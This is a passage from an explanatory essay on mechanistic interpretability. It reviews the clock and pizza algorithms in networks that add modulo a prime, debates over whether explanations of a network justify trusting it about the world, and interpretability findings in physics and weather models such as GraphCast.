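A cosine equals 1 when its angle is a whole number of turns, and is smaller otherwise. The angle here is k(a + b − c)/P turns. Since P is prime and k is smaller than P, this is a whole number only if a + b − c is a multiple of P, that is, if c is the right remainder. The algorithm never has to subtract P, because an angle that passes a full turn starts again from zero.

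Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, with k = 1. One step is 360/7 = 51.43 degrees, so 5 sits at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The coordinates of 5 are −0.223 and −0.975, and those of 4 are −0.901 and −0.434. The first two identities give

cosine: (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) = 0.201 − 0.423 = −0.222  
sine: (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

These are the coordinates of the point at 102.9 degrees, where the number 2 sits, and 9 does leave 2 when divided by 7. The third identity then gives these scores, here for two frequencies:

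| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score at k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score at k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but 1 and 3 score fairly close to it. Adding a second frequency makes the gap much wider. Extra frequencies matter much more with 113 numbers on the circle, where the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

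### The evidence that the network does this

Someone could write down this algorithm without examining a network, so the important question is whether this network uses it. Some of the evidence comes from the weights. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies, shows that the embedding uses only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any notable degree. The later layers mainly use five of those. The weights that turn the 512 units' activations into scores consist almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies, with less than 0.55 per cent left over.

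The identities themselves show up in the activations. Nanda and colleagues took the combination of activations that feeds the cosine at frequency 14, and found that it was approximately

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

This is very nearly 44 times the first identity. There are ten such combinations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the matching identity explained between 93 and 98 per cent of the variance in each. Most individual units also fitted a simple formula. Replacing the activations of 433 of the 512 units with the values of such formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

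The next step was ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. Keeping only the ten combinations of activations that the algorithm needs halved the loss, and keeping everything except those ten made the network perform worse than random guessing.

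The evidence is very strong that the network computes the sine and cosine of the sum and relies on them for its answers, but weaker on how it computes them. The ablations mostly test the output of the layer of 512 units, so they do not establish how products like cos(wa)cos(wb) arise. A single unit can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with zero, so it has no obvious way to multiply two numbers.

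Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues detect the general method forming inside the network long before its test results improved. They went back to copies of the network from earlier in training and measured how well each did with only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes, but performance on new sums did not improve until about 9,400. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), grokking is still the setting in which researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely.

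### Clock or pizza?

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the algorithm above the "clock" in *The Clock and the Pizza* and reported that closely related networks use a different one. They worked modulo 59. In one version of the network, they fixed the attention layer to weight both numbers equally, which leaves the later units with little more than the average of the two embeddings.

The average of the two inputs' positions on the circle is enough to find the answer. For example, 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 both equal 2 modulo 7. At k = 1, the midpoint between 5 and 4 and the midpoint between 3 and 6 both lie in the direction 231.4 degrees from the centre, which is half the sum of the two inputs' angles. If the network can double this angle, it gets 462.9 degrees, which is equivalent to 102.9 degrees, the angle of 2. Zhong and colleagues called this the pizza algorithm because it uses positions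 inside the disc, and each answer has its own slices.

The two midpoints differ in their distance from the centre. On a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of 5 and 4 is 0.90 from the centre, and that of 3 and 6 is only 0.22. In general, the pizza algorithm gives the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the clock's score multiplied by the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Its scores are therefore weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other on the circle, and other frequencies have to compensate. At k = 2, the distance for 3 and 6 is 0.90. The pizza algorithm's advantage is that it needs only absolute values, which such units can compute easily, where the clock needs multiplication.

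Researchers can tell the formulas apart by testing whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between the two numbers. It depended strongly on that difference in the network with fixed attention, but not in the ordinary network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated a single circle in the embedding of the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. They also trained many networks with designs between these two. Some seemed to use a mixture of the algorithms, and others used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy placed the numbers on circles at all, and researchers could not have learned any of this from the networks' test scores.

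That still left the layer of 512 units, which both teams had treated as a black box. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how it doubles the angle in pizza networks. Each unit belongs mainly to one frequency and has its own offset, φ. Its input depends on half the angle of the sum, shifted by φ, and its effect on the scores is a wave shifted by twice φ. The offsets are spread roughly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units approximates an integral:

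∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ goes once round the circle. An integral is the area under a curve, and each unit contributes one thin rectangle to the estimate. For the four frequencies in the main network they studied, the estimate was off by 3 to 5 per cent. They also used the explanation to prove limits on the error without trying every input, though these limits were much looser, at 48 to 70 per cent.

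Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fitted their pizza network's overall scores better than the pizza formula did, explaining 98 per cent of the variance compared with 86 per cent. This is because most units carry a second, fainter wave at twice their main frequency, which boosts the scores where the pizza algorithm is weak. An analyst who looked only at the scores would therefore have wrongly concluded that the network used the clock algorithm.

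*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler network with no attention layer and describes the units' combined effect as a majority vote. Each unit gives a noisy signal, and the noise cancels because the units' offsets are evenly spread. The paper also explains why each unit ends up with a single frequency. Each unit starts training with all the frequencies at random strengths, and the one with the best combination of initial strength and alignment outgrows the rest.

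### One algorithm or several?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock, the pizza and the other solutions are all versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder restricts the number to an evenly spaced set, and only 10 is in both sets. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to divide by, but waves can narrow the candidates in a similar way. A wave is positive for some answers and negative for others, so each frequency favours a different set, and a handful of frequencies single out one answer.

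This account led to the prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found that it did, in both transformers and plainer networks. They compare the networks to two programs that implement the same standard search procedure with different data structures.

In December 2025 several of the same researchers made the stronger claim that the clock does not arise in practice at all (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025, *On the geometry and topology of representations*). In a clock network, the state after the attention layer would depend only on the sum, so 5 + 4 and 3 + 6 would produce the same state. In a pizza network the two states would differ, because one pair's midpoint is much closer to the centre. The researchers examined a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock, and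 found that the inputs to its units formed the same disc as in a pizza network. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the two designs were almost indistinguishable.

If they are right, the 2023 account of the adding network needs correcting only for the middle of the computation. The circle at the start and the cosines at the end still hold, as do the ablation results, which mainly tested the end. The evidence is fairly persuasive, since part of it comes from a network that the other side had chosen as its example. But not everyone has adopted the correction. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (October 2026) still describes the network of Nanda and colleagues as a clock. Part of the disagreement is about how coarsely to describe an algorithm, which is one of several reasons investigators can explain the same network differently.

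### What complete success would establish

The philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, compare this kind of research to the life sciences. They think much work on explaining AI divides the problem into pieces and never shows how a trained system works as a whole. They recommend the coordinated discovery strategies that biologists use to find out how an organism's parts work together. In the adding network, for example, Fourier analysis of the weights suggested an algorithm and ablations confirmed parts of it, but researchers exposed the doubt about the attention layer only by changing the design and then studying the geometry.

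Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as producing explanations that are "Model-level, Ontic, Causal-Mechanistic, and Falsifiable". Roughly, an explanation should be about the trained network itself, refer to things that really exist in it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation. The clock account meets all four criteria, and its critics may well have refuted part of it.

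Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Training data has structure because the world has structure, and a network can do well on new cases only by picking up some of it. They count an extracted explanation as faithful to the extent that its intermediate states match the network's, layer by layer; matching outputs are not enough. By this standard, it would be a mistake to say that a network running the pizza algorithm runs the clock algorithm, even if the two gave identical scores. They acknowledge that the whole project depends on the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise.

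They also argue that someone who treats a network as an oracle can believe its predictions only for outside reasons, such as its track record, and that interpretability researchers should instead base belief on the content of the explanation inside the network. This would be very close to the justification that theory gives a simulation, but it requires more than a faithful explanation. When the procedure in this section succeeds completely, it establishes the implementation claim that a given network carries out a given algorithm. If the pendulum network computed the polynomial that approximates the sine over the training swings, it could pass every interchange intervention and still make wrong predictions at the top of the circle.

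This was not a concern with the adding network. Trigonometry proves the algorithm correct for every pair of numbers, independently of the network. Each sum has an exact answer, and there are only 12,769 sums, so researchers could also check them all. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work.

They also had the right mathematics for recognising what they found. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Huu Danh Nguyen, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Earlier researchers had reported that transformers that multiply modulo a prime used all frequencies with no clear pattern. Nguyen put the numbers in a different order. Modulo 7, for example, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number except 0. Labelling each number by its exponent turns multiplication into addition of the labels. So 2 × 4 becomes 3² × 3⁴ = 3⁶, which brings the sequence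 back to 1, and 8 does leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

With the numbers modulo 113 in the corresponding order, four frequencies stood out in the embedding, and 496 of the 512 units each followed essentially a single wave. None of the units did in the usual order. Huu Danh Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network relies on these waves is weaker than it is for addition. Researchers missed the regularity until one of them tried a relabelling that number theorists already knew, and nobody has a comparable relabelling to try on a network that predicts clouds.

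## If the algorithm is known, is there reason to think it is right about the world?

Suppose researchers reverse-engineer a forecasting network as thoroughly as others have reverse-engineered the networks that add. Anyone who trusts its forecasts because of that work depends on the implementation claim and also on an adequacy claim, which is that the algorithm gives correct results about the target system over a stated range of conditions. The reasoning goes:

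- Under conditions C, the network carries out algorithm A.
- Under conditions C, algorithm A gives correct results about the target system.
- So under conditions C, the network gives correct results about the target system.

Ablations, interchange interventions and analyses of weights are evidence that a network implements a particular algorithm. They can't be evidence that the algorithm is right about the target system, because their results would be the same if that system were different. If pendulums began to obey a new law tomorrow, an analyst would still find the same algorithm in a network trained on the old records, but the network's forecasts would be wrong.

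Trigonometry was enough to prove the adequacy claim for the adding networks, but the same claim about a network that predicts the behavior of planets or clouds requires evidence about the world.

Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that any prediction from a network depends on the premise that the target system behaves according to the function the network computes. In an ordinary network this is one enormous premise, and the main evidence for it is a record of accurate predictions. The corresponding premise of a weather simulation breaks up into smaller ones, such as that air obeys the Navier–Stokes equations, which scientists also use to explain very different phenomena. Reverse-engineering might break up the network's premise in a similar way. Researchers could then look for evidence about each part separately, though they would still have to find it.

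### A faithful account of an accurate model

A closely related argument comes from Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. They criticise a common practice in which scientists train a network to predict something, explain how the network does it, and present the explanation as a finding about the world. They describe this as a chain, in which each arrow means "approximates":

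explanation → model → phenomenon

A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens. Neither reliability nor faithfulness compares how the model works with how the phenomenon works, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness wouldn't show that the two work the same way. Most of the methods Oh and Jin discuss rank a model's inputs by their influence, but a footnote extends their argument to mechanistic interpretability. A circuit-level account gives more information than a ranking, but the extra information is about the network rather than the phenomenon.

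Their appendix defends this with three cases. In 2021 DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect a viral respiratory infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on images kept out of training, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Maps of the most influential regions highlighted odd places, including the markers that label left and right. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers helped reveal which source an image came from. The maps were faithful to the networks, but they presented the markers in the same way as cloudy patches on the lungs. People needed to know about radiology and the sources of the images to see that the markers were irrelevant to the infection.

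A misleading clue could also hold in every population that researchers can test. Oh and Jin suggest that how patients are positioned for an X-ray might be such a clue. A network that relied on positioning would then make the same predictions on all the available data as one that relied on signs of disease, and more data of the same kind would not help researchers tell them apart. An image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would help, as would images from a ward where everyone is positioned alike, but to get either, researchers must already know something about the disease or the hospital.

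Oh and Jin imagine two networks that match the phenomenon on every possible input, though only one goes through the same steps as the phenomenon. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who infers the phenomenon's structure from the explanation would be right with that network and wrong with the other. Her evidence is equally good in both cases, so if she is right, it is by luck.

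This seems correct as an argument about structure, by which Oh and Jin mean the causes and mechanisms behind a phenomenon. But a forecaster needs less than that, and they agree that a reliable record can justify belief in a prediction. To her, the two perfect networks are equally good. She should worry more about positioning, where two networks with the same test record disagree about a patient who was not in the test. A faithful explanation can show her which of the two networks she has, and no amount of ordinary testing can. She needs radiology to know that relying on positioning is a mistake, but she could not have learned from radiology alone that her network does it.

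So interpretability can make knowledge from elsewhere relevant to a particular network. How much that helps depends on which algorithm the researchers find.

### An algorithm that physicists already know

Kantamneni and colleagues trained 25 transformers of different sizes to continue the motion of a simple harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring, using 5,000 series of 65 positions and velocities. Without friction, if the frequency is ω and the time step is h, the exact rule for moving a weight from position x and velocity v to its next state is

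new position = x cos(ωh) + (v/ω) sin(ωh)  
new velocity = v cos(ωh) − ωx sin(ωh)

The researchers concluded that their networks use the matrix exponential method, an exact rule whose four multipliers of x and v depend only on ω and h. They compared it with two approximate methods that work only for short steps. One of these, the Taylor expansion, replaces the sine and cosine with the first few terms of a polynomial. If a weight starts at rest at x = 1 and ωh is 3, the exact rule puts it at −0.99, but a Taylor expansion with terms up to h³ puts it at −3.5. This value of ωh is within the range of the training data.

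Kantamneni and colleagues ran four tests on the intermediate quantities each method computes. They checked whether they could read a quantity from the activations, whether networks that encoded it better also predicted better, how much of the variation in the activations it explained, and whether altering it changed the output as it would if the network used that method. The matrix exponential did best on all four tests. Its multipliers explained up to 78 per cent of the variation in a network's activations at one stage of the computation, compared with 53 and 42 per cent for the other methods. When the researchers overwrote activations with values calculated from the multipliers alone, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than guessing.

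This is good but inconclusive evidence for the implementation claim. Seven networks failed the last test, and the researchers acknowledge that the networks may also use other methods. When the researchers added friction, the multipliers explained at most 16 per cent of the variation.

If we accept that the networks implement the rule, the evidence that the rule is adequate comes from mathematics and physics rather than from the networks. The rule provably solves the oscillator equation exactly, for any frequency and any time step. Newton's laws give the error from treating a pendulum as an oscillator. A real swing takes 0.2 per cent longer than the oscillator formula predicts if the pendulum starts 10 degrees from the vertical, 1.7 per cent longer from 30 degrees, and 18 per cent longer from 90 degrees. The user of such a network would therefore know, before trying it, that it suits a clock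 pendulum but not a pendulum that swings over the top. Physics gives the user of a simulation very similar knowledge.

Knowing the algorithm justifies trust in new conditions only if the network still carries it out there. A network has learned something close to a cosine over its training range, whereas a program that needs a cosine calls a routine that works for any angle. Kantamneni and colleagues trained their networks on frequencies between about 0.8 and 3.9, and report accurate predictions for lower frequencies and for higher ones up to 4.7. These results don't justify inferring that the networks would follow the same rule at a frequency of 50. As with simulation software, the claim that the network implements the algorithm needs separate evidence in each new range.

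One way round this problem is to extract a formula and stop using the network. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) did this for the solar system in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. Their data were the half-hourly positions of 31 bodies from 1980 to 2013, taken from NASA's Horizons system. They describe these as real observations, though Horizons calculates positions from a physical model fitted to observations. They trained a graph network, which computes an interaction for every pair of bodies, on the first 30 years of data.

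They also built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network. The network adds up the interactions on each body and divides by an adjustable number that represents the body's mass, as the second law requires. The interactions within a pair are always equal and opposite, as the third law requires. But training alone determined how an interaction depends on distance and mass. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the part of the network that computes interactions. Newton's law of gravitation had the best balance of accuracy and simplicity among more than 100 million candidate formulas.

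The formula worked better than the network it came from. The network's orbits began to drift from the true ones after several months, and the formula's orbits were more accurate over the three years kept out of training. When the researchers replaced the learned interactions with the formula and re-estimated the masses, the average error fell from 9.1 to 1.6 per cent. The formula was more useful because it was not perfectly faithful to the network, since a perfectly faithful formula would have reproduced the network's mistakes.

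Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to work for galaxies, where they say the network could not. Most astronomers do use Newton's law on that scale, though they have to assume a great deal of dark matter to make the motions fit. They have good grounds for using it, but those grounds come from centuries of work on gravity. If nobody had recognised the formula as Newton's law, its good fit to 31 bodies in one solar system would be slight evidence about galaxies.

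Beisbart calls this experiment a case of "explanation in, explanation out", because the researchers needed knowledge of mechanics to design the network. Oh and Jin similarly say that if researchers build causal assumptions into a network and later find them there, the support for those assumptions still comes from outside. Beisbart's phrase is a little unfair to Lemos and colleagues, since they didn't build the inverse-square law into their network. But their search allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which are enough to write Newton's law of gravitation. The same search on the pendulum network could have returned a polynomial, but not the sine of an angle, which can't be written with those operations.

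### A formula that nobody had seen

Researchers had already used an earlier version of this method on a problem whose answer they did not know. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), they trained a graph network on a detailed simulation of dark matter and extracted a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the masses of nearby cosmic structures.

A formula like this is a hypothesis, because no established theory supports it. It might describe how dark matter gathers or just a quirk of one simulation. The network's accuracy can't show which, because it was measured on that same simulation. Physicists would have to test the formula on simulations that make different assumptions, and eventually on observations.

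The history of Newton's law shows how much such testing can achieve. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut used the law to calculate that the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would delay the return of Halley's comet by 618 days. The comet passed closest to the sun in March 1759, about a month from the date he gave. That result would have strongly supported a law fitted only to planets. Extracting a formula makes such tests easier, because anyone can apply a formula for the force between two masses to a comet or the tides, whereas a network that takes in the positions of 31 particular bodies has no input for either.

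Oh and Jin accept this more modest use of explanations as a source of hypotheses. They add that a description of a network becomes a hypothesis about the world only when someone connects it to existing theory, to evidence from similar systems, or to a possible test. Oh's earlier paper, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), took a consistent position, arguing that scientists can learn about phenomena from explanations that only approximate a model, provided they test those explanations empirically. Lemos and colleagues also recommend further experiments on any formula their method produces.

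### Orbits without gravity

Researchers may instead find that a network relies on shortcuts that work on familiar cases but have no general justification. Vafa and colleagues think this is true of their transformer, which predicted orbits almost perfectly but implied a different wrong law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. Its average squared error one time step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that each planet stays where it is, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

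They tried to rule out other reasons for the wrong laws. When they gave a very simple prediction method the true state of each system, the same formula search found Newton's law for all five samples, so neither the data nor the search was at fault. They also trained a new transformer on two-body systems with similar masses, and the search returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, where m₁ is one of the masses and r is the distance. This force does weaken with distance, but the formula is still wrong.

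In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small data sets in which the correct answer was a simple function of the planets' true state. They trained a copy of the transformer a little further on each data set and compared the copies' answers on new cases. The copies tended to give similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones. The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it has separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

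Networks trained on the board game Othello show a similar pattern. When they were trained further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, they often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the real one. The networks seem to have kept little more information than they needed to choose a legal move, which was their original task.

None of this involved looking inside the networks, but Liu and colleagues did look inside the orbit transformer, and they trace part of its failure to how it receives positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones. Training only partly repaired this. The best linear estimate of position from those lists had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as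 four blurred clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without a good map of positions can't work out distances, and so can't work out gravity. That may be too strong, because the transformer's forecasts are so precise that it must have accurate information about positions in some form. Liu and colleagues allow that the form might not be linear.

Their own transformers received positions as ordinary numbers, but Newton's gravitational force appeared clearly, with an R² of about 0.999, only in the transformers limited to two past positions. So Vafa and colleagues' result does not reflect a fixed limit on what transformers can learn, at least for one planet orbiting a fixed sun.

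The evidence about what these transformers compute is weaker than the evidence for the oscillator, because Liu and colleagues read quantities off the activations but did not alter them. They could recover the force with an R² of about 0.9 even from the transformers that used 100 past positions and seemed to work with ellipses. A quantity can therefore be largely readable from a network that apparently works in some other way.

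When researchers establish that a network relies on shortcuts, its past successes are still evidence that it will work on similar cases. The orbit transformer remains an excellent predictor of orbits like those it trained on, but its users have no reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere and should restrict its use. In the X-ray case, knowing about the markers would have been a reason not to use the networks in other hospitals, whereas the test scores revealed the problem only after the networks had failed.

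### Does the algorithm have to resemble its target?

It is hard to say whether a network that fits ellipses uses a shortcut or a theory. An ellipse doesn't explain what makes a planet move, but planets follow ellipses by Kepler's first law, and Newton's theory implies that the orbit is an exact ellipse when a single planet is bound to a single sun. If the implementation claim holds, a user can rely on the network for any such orbit, including orbits more elongated than those in the training data. She also knows that it will fail for a comet that passes close to Jupiter. She can know this even if nothing inside the network corresponds to a force.

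To trust predictions outside the tested range, the user therefore needs a reason to think the algorithm is accurate there. Sharing the target's structure is only one possible reason. Physicists rely on Newton's law of gravitation even though, according to general relativity, it gets the structure wrong, since no force pulls the planets towards the sun. Relativity also gives the size of the resulting error. It is largest for Mercury, whose orbit turns by an extra 0.012 degrees per century, and most calculations can ignore that.

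Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network that generalises must have picked up some of the structure of the world, which is an objection to the conclusion that networks need outside evidence. The ellipse-fitting network has picked up some of that structure, because elliptical orbits are a real regularity. But the regularity lasts only until a third body comes close, and the network's success with ordinary orbits does not reveal this limit, so outside evidence is still needed.

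Sullivan argues in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that a learned model can represent its target without resembling it. She compares learned models to the highly idealised "toy models" that scientists already use, such as Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In Schelling's model, people on a checkerboard move if too few of their neighbours are like them, and mild preferences are enough to segregate the board. No real city works like this, since the model leaves out institutional racism and the cost of moving, but it still supports the true conclusion that mild preferences can make cities prone to segregation.

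On the account that Sullivan favours, representation depends on a key for translating facts about the model into claims about the target. A photograph with inverted colours looks less like the person in it than an ordinary one does, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from both. Similarly, a network that detects skin cancer from images shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels may represent moles well, even though its calculations do not resemble skin.

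If Sullivan is right, an algorithm's being unlike anything in nature is not in itself a reason to distrust it. But her view still requires evidence about the world. Schelling's model shows how segregation could arise, but showing that it arose that way in Chicago requires evidence about Chicago. Sullivan says that most learned models likewise offer only possible explanations until other evidence links them to their targets. She recommends asking whether a model's idealisations fail but leaves open what counts as failure, which is the difficult part for a forecaster.

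The pendulum network shows how much outside knowledge this can take. Suppose an analyst finds that it computes the fifth-degree polynomial approximation to the sine, even beyond its training data. Although nothing in a pendulum corresponds to the fifth power of an angle, the user can compare the polynomial with the sine in Newton's law. They agree to within 1 per cent up to about 100 degrees from the vertical, and differ by about 4 per cent at 120 degrees and 30 per cent at 150. So the user has a reason to trust the network beyond the 88 degrees of its training data, and knows roughly at what angle to stop trusting it.

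He needed Newton's law to work this out, and someone who has the law could just run the simulation, so the exercise looks pointless for a pendulum. It would make more sense for a network like the one Rasp and his colleagues trained to imitate a storm-cloud simulation that requires too much computation to run for long.

Sometimes much less theory is enough to rule an algorithm out. When the rod points straight up, the left and right sides of the pendulum are mirror images, so there can be no sideways pull. A person could know this without knowing Newton's law, and it shows that the polynomial is wrong at the top, where its value is not zero. The pendulum network has only two inputs, and its user could have found the same fault by testing it at that position. But a weather network takes in the state of the whole atmosphere, and nobody can try every state, so its users would need some idea of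 the rule it follows to know which states to try.

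## What has been found inside models of weather and fluids?

Learned models already do work that once required a physics-based simulation. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running one operationally alongside its physical model in February 2025. Researchers have looked inside such models and found features that match cyclones, sea ice or humidity, and in some cases they have changed a forecast by altering a feature. None of the studies below recovers a full forecasting algorithm, which would be the weather equivalent of the trigonometry in the adding network.

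Such a finding could be evidence that a network encodes a quantity, that it uses the quantity, or that it has learned the physical law. Suppose an analyst finds a pattern in the pendulum network's activations that rises and falls with the sine of the angle. The network then encodes the sine, because someone could read it off the activations, but the network might not use it. If strengthening the pattern shifts the predicted change in momentum to match, the network does use it. A network that computes the polynomial from earlier would pass both tests, because the polynomial matches the sine so closely over the training swings. The network has learned the law only if its internal quantities depend on one another as the law requires, including in conditions where nobody has tested the forecasts.

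### What GraphCast's features track

GraphCast represents the atmosphere on a mesh of 40,962 nodes, about one for every 12,000 square kilometres of the Earth's surface. Each node has 512 activations. The network takes in the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, passes information between nodes through 16 layers, and predicts the weather six hours ahead. For longer forecasts, it runs again on its own output.

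MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 8 activations from 40 years of weather records. The autoencoder has 4,096 features, at most 32 of which can be active at a node. Some features follow the time of day, such as one that is active over deserts in the early morning. To look for cyclone features more systematically, they tested how well each feature by itself predicted whether a node was inside an area that people had marked on maps of tropical cyclones from 2019 to 2021.

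They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged nodes that really are in a cyclone) and recall (the share of cyclone nodes that get flagged). It is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

F1 = 2 × (nodes flagged correctly) / (nodes flagged + nodes in cyclones)

The best feature identified cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, while the best single neuron (one of the 512 activations taken alone) scored 0.01. A feature would score 0.48 if cyclones covered 25 nodes and it flagged 25 nodes, 12 of them correctly. This is far better than chance, because nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to one, but half of the nodes flagged by a feature with that score can still be outside cyclones.

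The autoencoder helped less with other kinds of weather. For atmospheric rivers, which are long, narrow bands of moist air, a single neuron scored 0.30, which was competitive with the autoencoder's features. For blocking, in which a stationary pressure system obstructs the usual eastward movement of weather, no feature scored above 0.1. GraphCast may represent blocking in a way that testing one feature at a time can't detect.

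Two of GraphCast's features grow and shrink over the year with the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and the other in the Antarctic. Sea ice is not among the network's inputs or outputs, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that GraphCast infers it from the weather, though they note that they show only a correlation. However, GraphCast does receive the time of year, and Arctic ice peaks around March and reaches its minimum around September every year, so a feature that only followed the polar seasons would look much the same. The evidence that GraphCast infers sea ice would be more convincing if the features were unusually weak in years with unusually little ice.

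### The comparison with an untrained network

Some of the structure in these features comes from the weather data, so it isn't evidence that the network has learned anything. MacMillan and Ouellette checked this by training another autoencoder on a GraphCast with random weights. Its features also had daily and yearly rhythms, because the data passing through the network have those rhythms.

They also compared the 20 most active features from each network. Those from the trained network looked much more like weather, while those from the untrained one mostly marked particular regions of the globe. This supports the view that training produced the weather-like features, but the comparison was made by eye. A cyclone score for the untrained network would be more informative. That network also receives wind and pressure data, in which a hurricane stands out, so its features might track cyclones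 without any training.

*Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) shows why such controls matter. The networks studied summarise satellite images of land, a different task from forecasting. On one of these networks, 88 per cent of the autoencoder's features matched at most one of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, whereas a typical raw activation matched 12. An autoencoder whose dictionary of directions stayed random throughout training had the same property, so the researchers attribute it to sparsity rather than to learned specialisation. The trained dictionary was much better only at reconstructing the activations, leaving an eighth as much of the variation unexplained.

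### Do the features keep their meaning?

Theory gives a simulation's variables meanings that stay the same from case to case. A feature with a similarly stable meaning would supply part of what a learned model lacks. Liu, Li and colleagues trained five new autoencoders for each of GraphCast's 16 layers, then tested the model's cyclone features on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. In the layer-8 autoencoder they studied most closely, the leading feature matched the cyclones' positions with a median F1 of 0.51.

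The feature was faint and patchy while Hurricane Dorian was forming. Its match with the storm reached an F1 of 0.85 on 1 September 2019, when the storm was well developed, and the feature later weakened while the storm was still there. Someone using this feature to detect cyclones would miss parts of young storms, which are often the ones forecasters most want to know about. Intensity was much harder to locate than position. The effective number of features related to intensity was about 700, compared with about 18 for position.

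A feature's meaning can also vary from place to place. Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, found a direction in a smaller version of GraphCast that tracks the humidity of air near the ground. They fitted it to a region around the Sahel, and it also matched the humidity over Australia and parts of the oceans. The match weakened at around 50 degrees of latitude. Cold air holds little moisture, so there may be less to match there, but it isn't clear that the direction measures the same thing everywhere, as a hygrometer does. Tempest and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

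Researchers can also follow how a forecast develops from layer to layer. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) describes small trained translators that turn the activations after each layer into an ordinary weather map. Liu, Li and colleagues cite this work as evidence that GraphCast's forecast improves gradually through the layers, and their own results fit that. From layer 8 onwards, but not in earlier layers, the leading cyclone feature matched a storm's position six hours later better than its current position. This shows roughly where the network begins to represent the future storm, but not how it calculates the storm's movement.

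Similar evidence exists for Aurora, a Microsoft weather model. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) reports that the model's activations separate the seasons and reflect the vertical structure of the atmosphere. All of these results concern what the models encode. Liu, Li and colleagues say their own results establish "correspondence rather than use".

### Strengthening a hurricane from inside the network

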